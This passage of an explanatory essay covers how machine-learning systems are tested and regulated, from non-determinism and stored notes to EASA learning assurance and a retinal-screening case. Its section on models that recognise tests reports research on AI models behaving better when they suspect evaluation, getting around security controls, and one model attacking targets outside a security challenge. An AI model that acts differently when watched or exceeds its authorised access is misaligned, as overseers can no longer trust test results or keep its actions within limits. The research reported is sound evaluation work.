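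Memorisation can also inflate a test score. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test pictures were also in the training data, and the model has memorised them. If it gets 80% of the other 700 right, it will score 86% overall, and the extra 6 points will disappear in use. The DoD's manual on testing AI-enabled systems (2024) guards against this by requiring an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see.

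## Why frozen weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour

A score on an independent test set predicts how a model will perform once deployed only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Freezing the weights does not guarantee this. Someone who no longer pictures a model as self-rewriting software or a store of answers might still picture a released model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. That description fits the engine classifier exactly, language models less well, and agents least well. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, search files or send messages.

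### Four things called non-determinism

Engineers call a program deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. People describe AI as non-deterministic for at least four reasons, and each requires a different test.

Training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, as with the versions of the eye-disease model that gave different results on images from an unfamiliar camera. But a hospital installs only one version, and that version's weights do not change.

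Sampling is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ temperature) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ temperature) over all candidates

Temperature is a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose the only candidates are "inspect", with a score of 2, and "release", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%, and at 0.5 they are 88% and 12%. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

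Even with frozen weights, a model's output for the same input can vary because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) explains why the order of addition changes. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in yours, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model outputs.

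Thinking Machines asked a large open-weight model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

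Both birthplaces are correct, but such differences matter more for models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead such a model into a different chain of reasoning and affect its accuracy. Changing the batch size or the number or version of the graphics processors had this effect.

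The remaining reason is that people fail to predict what a model will do. The missile classifier that mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher may do so every time it receives the same picture. The developers did not expect this error, even though it is not random.

| Source of variation | Can one frozen model answer the same input differently? | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | No, because each run produces a separate model | Train several copies and compare them, then test the one for release |
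| Sampling | Yes | Repeat each input many times and report how often each answer appears |
| Numerical differences | Yes, if the hardware or load varies | Repeat inputs at temperature 0 on the hardware used in service, under a realistic load |
| Unpredicted behaviour | No | Try more varied inputs |

When a model samples its answers, testers may have to repeat a question hundreds of times to find a rare failure. If the model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, 100 repeats have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 repeats still have about a 5% chance.

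### What the military manual means by "stochastic"

The DoD manual on testing AI-enabled systems describes AI models as "often complex and stochastic". Its glossary defines "stochastic" as having a random pattern that people can analyse statistically but may not be able to predict precisely. This definition could cover all four kinds of variation.

Elsewhere the manual tells testers to consider the "stochastic behavior of the system", and explains that the same training inputs may produce different models over several training runs. That is correct for repeated training, but "behavior of the system" sounds like it refers to how a fielded weapon behaves. The manual also warns of "difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions, which is a problem of prediction. Sampling is barely relevant because the manual does not apply to generative AI.

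A tester who takes "stochastic" to mean that a frozen classifier answers at random could waste effort on repeated tests. Suppose the tester has time for 1,000 runs and shows the classifier 100 pictures ten times each, and it gets 90% right. If the tester treats these as 1,000 independent results, the margin of error appears to be about 1.9 percentage points either way. But the classifier gives the same answer to the same picture each time, so the repeats add no information and the true margin is about 5.9 points, as it would be for 100 runs. Showing 1,000 different pictures once each would have given the smaller margin. Testing a language model that samples its answers requires both different questions and repeats.

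The word doesn't seem to have distorted the manual's requirements. Statistical testing would make sense even if nothing in the weapon were random, because nobody knows in advance which vehicles it will encounter. The manual also tells testers to deploy the trained model in its planned hardware and software environment, and to consider what happens when developers compress or convert it for a different platform. Those are good ways to catch numerical differences.

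### A month of notes

Randomness is usually a smaller source of change than the input. The question a user types is only part of what a language model receives:

output = f(weights, instructions, question, earlier conversation, stored notes, retrieved documents, tool results, random draws)

The function f may be completely fixed, yet the answer to one question can change whenever anything else in the brackets does.

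In-context learning uses information in the conversation. If a mechanic pastes in three engine reports labelled with the airline's private fault codes, the model can often label a fourth, although nobody trained it on those codes. With retrieval, other software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the input. With tools, the model writes a command, such as a database query, and the software runs it and adds the result to the input. With stored memory, the software saves notes from one session and inserts them into later ones.

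Suppose the airline gives its mechanics an assistant built on a frozen language model. On 1 March, a mechanic asks whether to open an engine with vibration 3 and power 2. The assistant retrieves the maintenance manual and answers yes. During March, mechanics open 12 engines with similar readings and find them all healthy, because the airline has fitted new mounts. The software saves a note after each job. On 31 March, another mechanic asks the same question in the same words. The input now includes the 12 notes, and the assistant advises leaving the engine closed and measuring again in a week. The weights are the same on both days, so a checksum of them would not detect the change in advice.

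The new advice is probably better for an engine with a new mount, but if this engine still has an old mount, a worn bearing may stay in service. Online learning carries the same risk. Notes have an advantage over weights because an engineer can read them and delete the misleading one.

Products already keep notes of this kind, at least over long working sessions. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's coding tool Codex used to summarise the session when the window filled up, which could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With Astra, Codex can carry notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default within weeks.

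Ordinary software also behaves this way. A flight-planning program recommends a different route when someone updates its weather data, and nobody calls that learning. But its programmers decided in advance what a wind speed could affect, and they can test the program with high, low and missing values. A note in plain English has no such limits, so a sentence about engine mounts could also change the assistant's advice on oil leaks.

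### Same weights, different product

Other parts of a product can change a model's behaviour even without stored notes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and computer security, while Mythos relaxes certain safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better with safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that its chat service adds to every conversation.

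A single product can also run more than one set of weights. When a safeguard in Fable 5.1 detects a risky request, it can pass the conversation to an older model. Anthropic tested this arrangement and found it made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the older models were less well aligned. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the earlier Fable 5, roughly 8% of tasks switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to choose between scoring the model alone and scoring what a customer would get.

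### Do the existing categories fit?

The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI by whether a system adapts in its operating environment. The airline's assistant is learned AI if judged by its weights, but the FAA's concerns about learning AI apply to it almost word for word. The designer does not control the assistant's notes, which may contain inaccurate information or lessons that don't generalise.

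The FDA's 2019 term "locked" is no easier to apply. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input, so whether the assistant is locked depends on what counts as its input. Apart from sampling and rounding, it is locked if the input is all the text that reaches the model, including the notes, but not if the input is only the mechanic's question. The definition also requires that the algorithm not change with use, and the store of notes grows with every job. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. That might describe saving and rereading notes, but the FDA's 2019 examples were about updating algorithms.

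Both pairs of terms still work for the engine classifier, which has no memory apart from its weights, but not for systems that also store information outside their weights.

None of this requires a widely used system whose weights change during use, and it is unclear whether any leading chatbot or agent of 2026 works that way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their September models describe notes, instructions and safeguards, but do not mention updating weights during users' conversations. Anthropic gives its model a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and reports most results for its "final snapshots", which suggests that training ended before release. A company could still change the weights of a model in service without saying so, and users would struggle to distinguish the effect from that of stored notes.

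Recommendation and advertising systems are a more likely exception. Some operators train them continuously on recent clicks and deploy new weights within minutes or hours. This is either online learning or very fast retraining, depending on whether the operator treats each set of weights as a new version.

### Models that recognise tests

Test questions often look different from real ones, and a frozen model can respond to the difference. This can make tests a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour in use. Researchers call the ability to tell test questions from real ones "evaluation awareness". The term does not imply consciousness.

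*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 language models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a real need or an assessment. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at detecting tests, on the same ranking measure that the Michigan researchers used for the Epic sepsis model. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. For each company that keeps its weights private, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger open-weight models also tended to be better at detecting tests.

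Studies that ask models whether a record looks like real use may partly measure writing style. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use records from all six, every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so their results show what a model can recognise when prompted, not whether it would consider the question unprompted. They treat their figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

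Other researchers look for signs that a model raises the possibility of a test in its own written reasoning. The figures vary widely with the setting:

| Model | Setting | Reasoning that mentions a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo Research's tests for scheming, 2025 | Up to a third of runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort, 2026 | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
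| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks, 2026 | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same replays | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

The first row comes from Li and colleagues and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo, an independent evaluator, builds scenarios designed to elicit deception from a model. OpenAI's replays take tasks that its staff had given to Codex and have the new model continue them from partway through, while another model simulates the tools' responses. The replays resemble ordinary work far more than Apollo's scenarios do, which probably explains their lower rates.

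Written reasoning does not reveal everything that affects an answer, so these counts may be too low. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models wrote with their internal activity. They built a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal numbers, by averaging the differences in those numbers across 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. At the best layer of each network, the probe scored above 0.7 at separating real chats from questions in an honesty test. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test contained no sign of awareness of being tested.

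The real chats and the honesty questions also differ in style and subject, so the probe may also be partly detecting those differences. The experiment still gives good reason not to assume that a model has failed to recognise a test just because it doesn't mention one. Heidari and colleagues could also make the models mention tests more often by shifting their internal numbers in the direction the probe had identified.

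### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model would have behaved the same way without recognising it. The general relation is

rate of bad behaviour = share recognised as tests × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate when not recognised

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use will be 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%, nearly five times as high. More tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the rate in use.

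The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for any leading model. OpenAI has some evidence that the gap in its replays is not large. Across 54,218 tasks, its monitor found 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by GPT-6 Astra, such as getting around security controls, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The improvement therefore doesn't come from those tasks, but unspoken recognition of tests could still have contributed.

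Apollo was more cautious about its own results. It told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

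Similar tests of whether a model stays within its authorised limits can also give very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute simulated difficult security challenges with internet access apparently left on by accident, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

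The second result may look worse than real behaviour would be, because the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation. Astra's reasoning often raised this possibility, and OpenAI reports that the institute could not yet tell how far it influenced the model's actions. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But if it sometimes mistakes a real environment for a simulated one, it could attack real systems. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

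Anthropic found signs of both effects in a set of conversations, most of which its monitoring had flagged as concerning. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into text. In some conversations, the text indicated that the model thought the situation was a staged test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the model behaved well while the text referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned. Because Anthropic selected these cases, they cannot be used to estimate how common either effect is.

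The risk that a model will recognise a test and behave differently mainly concerns language models. A vehicle classifier has no concept of a test, though it could still do better on a test range than elsewhere if the range resembles its training pictures. Testers can address that by testing it at other sites. Disguising a test is harder when the model can read the instructions, examine the files and notice that a simulated colleague replies too quickly.

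### Generative AI in the rules

Rule-makers have mostly responded by putting off rules for generative AI. The DoD manual's exclusion is meant to last until test procedures mature. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, because the manual also tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a fault in generated content.

Some of the manual's requirements would work well for an agent with stored notes. For example, test plans must use data and model versioning to identify how the inputs to AI components have changed over time. If the airline's assistant were a military system, a tester who followed this requirement would save a copy of the notes with each result, and would quickly find out why the assistant's advice on 31 March differed from its advice on 1 March.

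EASA is widening its scope in stages. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's November 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI to follow. EASA (2026) then opened a new issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to the announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and advanced automation in which the human user may not be present, but the announcement does not mention generative AI.

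Caution explains these exclusions better than a mistaken picture of frozen models does. Both authorities say they intend to extend their rules, and neither claims that a generative model is a fixed function. But the delay is a problem because it leaves the systems whose behaviour varies most with their inputs without detailed procedures.

The FDA has gone further towards a method of its own. In August 2026 it suggested an approach that borrows from how health systems assess and license clinicians, which suits a device whose possible answers nobody can list. Medical students also know when they are sitting an exam, so hospitals supervise new doctors on the wards instead of relying on exam results alone. Hospitals could audit an AI device's ordinary work in the same way, giving the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The comparison is weaker after licensing, because a doctor remains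 the same person while a manufacturer can replace a device's instructions, documents or fallback model overnight. The FDA would have to decide which of those changes required a new assessment.

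## What more accurate pictures would require

To decide which changes need a new assessment, a regulator has to understand four main points about what determines a system's behaviour. Developers fit a learned system's behaviour to data instead of programming it. Its performance depends on the conditions of use as well as on the model. Correcting one fault can cause others. A change in the model's inputs can change its behaviour even if its weights stay fixed.

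Each proposition leads to a requirement. Most of the older requirements in the table below should stay in force for the code around the model. They fail only when an assessor accepts compliance with them as evidence about the model itself.

| What is true of a learned system | Older requirement | What to add or put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is fitted, not written | Trace the code to requirements and measure structural coverage | Evidence about data and training, and tests on independent data with a stated confidence |
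| Performance is a relation between the model and its conditions of use | Approve the system once, then review it when the software changes | Approval for stated conditions, separate results for each, and monitoring in service |
| A correction can have effects elsewhere | Show that the fault has gone, or that developers can reprogram quickly | A case-by-case comparison of versions, with limits on harmful new errors |
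| Context can change behaviour | Check that the weights match the released version | The same check for instructions, documents and fallback models, and tests with realistic stored notes |

The last row matters most for systems like the airline's maintenance assistant. Its developer would treat the weights, the standing instructions and the document collection as one release, and would save the current notes with every answer. Testers would ask it the same question with no notes, with a month of accurate notes and with a few misleading ones. The airline could not practically approve each new note, but it could require a mechanic's signature before a note overrides the manual.

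### What a clean test can establish

A tester who sees no failures cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

If a model completes n trials without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. For 3,000 trials the limit is about 0.1%, because a model that failed once in 1,000 cases would get through 3,000 trials without failing only about 5% of the time. If the model fails once in the 3,000 trials, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

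The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. A camera used to detect runways can record 3,000 frames in under two minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the frames come from ten approaches and the model gets each approach entirely right or entirely wrong, the testers have only ten trials, and the limit is about 26%. Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If 30 of 3,000 separate trials took place in snow, the limit for snow is about 9.5%, so the overall figure would be badly misleading for an airport in Norway.

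Testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Aviation authorities generally want a failure that could destroy a large aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ requires about 3 ÷ λ hours without a failure, which is three billion hours for this target. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. Strictly, the count would restart whenever the developers retrained the model.

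Ordinary software could not pass such a test either, which is one reason DO-178C relies on traceable requirements instead. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, roughly what aviation guidance expects for "major" failures, takes only 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 such aircraft would fly in a year. Authorities do not assign failure rates to software levels in this way, and EASA says it excludes the two most demanding levels because experience is limited and methods are missing. But based on these figures, EASA's cutoff seems to be in about the right place.

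*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests covers a very large range of inputs. Formal verification can fill some of the gap where engineers can write the property they need to check as a formula. Where they can't, developers can limit the harm from the model's mistakes.

### A simpler system that can overrule the model

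Run-time limits are restrictions that a simpler program enforces while the model is working. For example, a neural network might steer a drone along a power line while a short, conventional program compares each command with fixed limits on height, speed and distance from the line. If a command would break a limit, the program blocks it and makes the drone hover.

Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. The drone then does something dangerous once in

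10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million hours

Engineers would need about 30 million failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate directly. They can instead test the two parts separately, with about 30,000 hours of flying for the network and 3,000 dangerous commands fed to the monitor in a simulator. If they have 95% confidence in each part, they have at least 90% confidence in both.

Multiplying the network's failure probability by the monitor's is valid only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same altimeter and it sticks, the network may fly too low while the monitor registers a safe height. Developers therefore need separate sensors or a good argument that a shared one is reliable. The fallback also has to be safe in the situation where it is used. Hovering is safe beside a power line, for example, but not when the battery is almost empty.

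These limits work best when a simple measurement separates safe from unsafe. Height does this for the drone, but no short program can judge whether a photograph shows a diseased eye, which is why a network is used. A monitor for such a network can check only whether the input is of an approved kind or whether the output is implausible.

Aircraft collision avoidance allows a stronger guarantee, because its networks imitate a table that still exists. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid called a Safety Net, which saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data remain correct. One way to build such a hybrid is to compare the network with the table at every grid point, list the table's advice wherever the two disagree, and use that advice instead of the network's. The single ACAS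 Xu network disagreed with its table at about 2.4 million points. At five bytes each, four for the location and one for the advice, the list would need about 12 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table. The hybrid would still repeat any bad advice in the table.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's learning assurance is the fullest attempt so far to turn the first two propositions into working rules for an industry. EASA defines it as the planned, systematic actions taken to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements and generalise, that is, perform well enough on data it was not trained on.

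The 2024 concept paper arranges the work in a W shape. Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W has two Vs, because developers verify the model once after training and again on the hardware that will run it. For the engine classifier, the steps would be:

1. State what the classifier must do, the range and distribution of vibration and power it will meet, and the quality of data it needs.
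2. Collect and label engine records, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the performance to expect, and confirm that the product cannot learn in service.
4. Train candidate models and choose one with the validation set.
5. Use the test set to measure the chosen model's performance, and check how it responds to sensor noise, extreme readings and inputs outside its declared range.
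6. Freeze the weights and convert the model to run on the airline's hardware.
7. Repeat the tests there and explain any difference.
8. Confirm that the data covered the declared conditions and that the tests covered every requirement.

Conventional software methods still apply to the code written in step 6. Developers must also keep the data sets and the tools that transformed them under version control, so that others can reproduce the result.

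EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if they retrain a model to remove a weakness found in testing, because the old set is no longer independent. For example, suppose 20 versions of a model are all 95% accurate, with unrelated errors. If all were tested on the same 1,000 records, the best score would be about 1.3 percentage points too high through luck alone.

Step 8 is much harder than it looks. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and counting the records in each. Ten ranges for vibration and ten for power make 100 boxes, which an airline could easily fill. A camera system whose performance depends on 12 conditions, such as sun angle, rain and runway markings, would have 10^12 boxes at ten ranges each. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes providing evidence of completeness in such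 cases as a significant engineering hurdle.

EASA's suggested method for measuring performance is more practical and requires coverage of every pair of conditions. Twelve conditions make 66 pairs and 6,600 combinations of ranges, which is feasible to test. But a model that fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the lens is dirty could pass, because the method doesn't require testing all three conditions together.

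EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. The concept paper gives this formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how flexible the family of models is. For the engine classifier, d = 2. With 10,000 records and δ = 5%, the gap is at most about 4.6 percentage points. For a network with d = 1 million, a similar guarantee would require about 3.5 billion training examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data.

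Its alternative is to derive the bound from a large test set, so that the bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test records, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This is sensible, but the guarantee then depends heavily on whether the test records resemble the data the model will see in operation.

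Some parts are still missing. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them. Their own method covers seven objectives, and they say it will not support a complete safety argument. The concept paper anticipates separate guidance for graphics processors, whose timing is hard to predict. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labelled answers, EASA will at first accept only components at the second-lowest of its five levels.

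### From concept paper to binding rules

The concept paper is not a regulation, but according to its 2023 roadmap, EASA had already begun applying its early concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. The formal rules are to come in stages. EASA's plan for them, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, has four parts: a general framework, ways to comply with it, changes to the aviation rules that the EU AI Act names, and changes to other aviation rules. The plan lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

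The November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out the general framework. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must train offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, while operators watch for falling performance. For now, the proposal also limits how critical an AI system's function can be.

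These choices fit the four propositions well. EASA refuses online learning outright, but it does not assume that a frozen model's performance is fixed. The refusal also looks like caution, since EASA says it applies "at this stage".

A second proposal is supposed to connect the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that EASA planned it for 2026. EASA's summary of recent work for a September 2026 conference lists the first proposal but not a second, and still describes Issue 03 of the concept paper as a proposal. Waller gives 2027 as the end of the current phase in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

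The November 2025 proposal responds to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, has postponed those duties and also amends the EU's main aviation safety law.

### The unfinished industry standard

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to meet such rules, as DO-178C provides for ordinary software. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, a European organisation, have worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that authorities will recognise it as a means of compliance, and reports that it too uses a W-shaped process and builds on DO-178C where possible.

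The standard's publication date has been pushed back repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) expected a first version in the second quarter of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still in draft on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, gives a target of 31 December 2026, with reports on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow by June 2027.

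The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. It will leave out information security and human factors. Under the draft, developers treat each model and its data processing as a single "constituent", so that conventional standards can still apply to everything around it.

Older pictures still appear in the committee's publications. EUROCAE's page says AI systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", although a frozen classifier of the kind the standard covers normally gives the same output for the same input. The slides describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which fits a written rule better than a model that is right 96% of the time. But the same slides equate safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, so "correct" probably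 means "above the threshold". The draft's scope, as described, does not depend on either phrase.

### A retinal screening device under both sets of requirements

An imaginary device screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A nurse photographs the eyes, and a frozen neural network refers the patient to a specialist or clears them for a year. The manufacturer must show that the device detects at least 80% of people with the disease.

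The device does well under the older rules. Engineers have traced its code to requirements and tested every branch. An auditor finds the training photographs varied and correctly labelled, and the algorithm is locked. In a trial with 1,000 participants, the device flags 172 of the 200 who have the disease, or 86%. The regulator authorises it and reviews it again only if the manufacturer changes the software.

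Under the revised requirements, the manufacturer has to report results separately for each condition that might matter. The trial used two camera models:

| Camera | People with the disease | Flagged | Share detected | Likely range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 144 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| B | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Both | 200 | 172 | 86% | 81% to 90% |

The overall result meets the 80% requirement, even allowing for chance, but the result for camera B does not. The regulator could authorise the device for camera A alone. A few lines of ordinary code would enforce that limit by reading the camera model from the image file and rejecting photographs from any other model. Engineers can test that code in the usual way.

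**Monitoring.** A year later, camera A's maker updates the camera's software to smooth its pictures, which blurs the tiny haemorrhages that the network relies on. The share of cases detected falls from 90% to 75%. The update has changed the context in which the model works but not the device's code or weights, so the device's manufacturer has nothing to submit.

Suppose the device screens 1,000 people a month, of whom 100 have the disease, and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. It flags about 180 people a month before the update and about 165 after it. The monthly total normally varies by about 12 either way, so the drop would be easy to miss.

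Checking the input photographs would find the problem sooner, because it doesn't require a diagnosis. If 5% of the trial photographs fell below a certain sharpness, then in a month with 1,000 photographs about 50 should too, give or take 7. A count of 80 would be very unlikely by chance. It would show only that the photographs had changed, so somebody would still have to find out whether the device was missing more disease.

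To check whether the device misses more disease after the update, a specialist could reread 300 randomly chosen photographs each month from patients the device had cleared. About 4 would show disease before the update and about 9 after it. Raising an alarm at 8 or more would detect the decline in about two months out of three, but would also produce a false alarm roughly once every 30 months.

The manufacturer retrains the network on smoothed pictures. It then runs the old and new versions on 400 photographs of diseased eyes that it did not use in training, some smoothed and some not. The old version misses disease in 40 and the new one in 32. The new version detects disease in 20 photographs that the old one missed, but misses it in 12 that the old one caught.

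The comparison depends on the 32 pictures that only one version gets right, since both versions are right or both are wrong on the other 368. The update gets 20 of the 32 right and misses 12. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. A specialist then examines the 12 new misses and finds that 5 are advanced cases that need treatment within weeks. If the manufacturer agreed in advance, perhaps in a change control plan, to allow no new misses of that kind, it has to keep working on the update. Meanwhile, it could ask clinics to turn the smoothing off.

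Someone still has to explain why all this evidence is enough. A safety case does this through a structured argument that connects the evidence to a claim about safety. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies safety cases to machine learning in six stages. Developers define what the model contributes to the safety of the whole system, set its safety requirements, and then justify the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. At every stage, they record their claim, evidence, reasoning and assumptions.

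For the retinal device, the main claim might be that screening with camera A is acceptably safe for patients who return every year. One supporting claim is that missing 10% of cases is tolerable, because the disease usually develops slowly and the next screening will probably catch them. If the two results were independent, 1% of people with the disease would be missed twice. But an unusual feature of someone's eye may make the device miss the disease both times. If such features cause half of the misses, about 5% of people with the disease would be missed twice. Testing the device on single photographs would not expose the assumption that the two results are independent, but a reviewer can find it in a written argument and ask for evidence.

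A safety case can also become a formality. An official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 people on board, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer should therefore look for reasons why a system might not be safe.

### Cost, expertise and simple rules

The revised requirements would cost more. A specialist would need about ten hours a month to reread 300 photographs at two minutes each, which a screening programme could probably afford. The trial is a bigger expense, because the manufacturer would need about 600 more participants to test camera B as thoroughly as camera A if one in five has the disease. A small company might decide to support only one camera.

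That could harm patients, because a clinic with camera B and no eye specialist nearby might then screen nobody, and detecting 70% of cases is better than detecting none. The regulator could allow camera B for a limited period if the label stated the lower figure and a remote specialist reread the photographs the device had cleared. Requirements tied to stated conditions make this compromise possible, whereas a single overall score would have hidden the need for it.

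The amount of assurance work should also depend on the risk. EASA proposes that tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. Nobody would have to repeat test flights to find out what a frozen model had learned, or raise neuron coverage for its own sake, which would save some effort.

The shortage of expertise is harder to solve. EASA concedes that judging whether a data set is complete usually takes extensive expert work and must be done case by case. It advises other authorities to form a small group with members from safety, data, cybersecurity and other fields, to hold informal technical discussions with applicants early, and to decide which evidence needs an independent assessor. Small authorities could share these assessors. Much of the routine work requires no knowledge of neural networks. For example, a clinic manager can check the camera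 model, and an inspector can compare a checksum.

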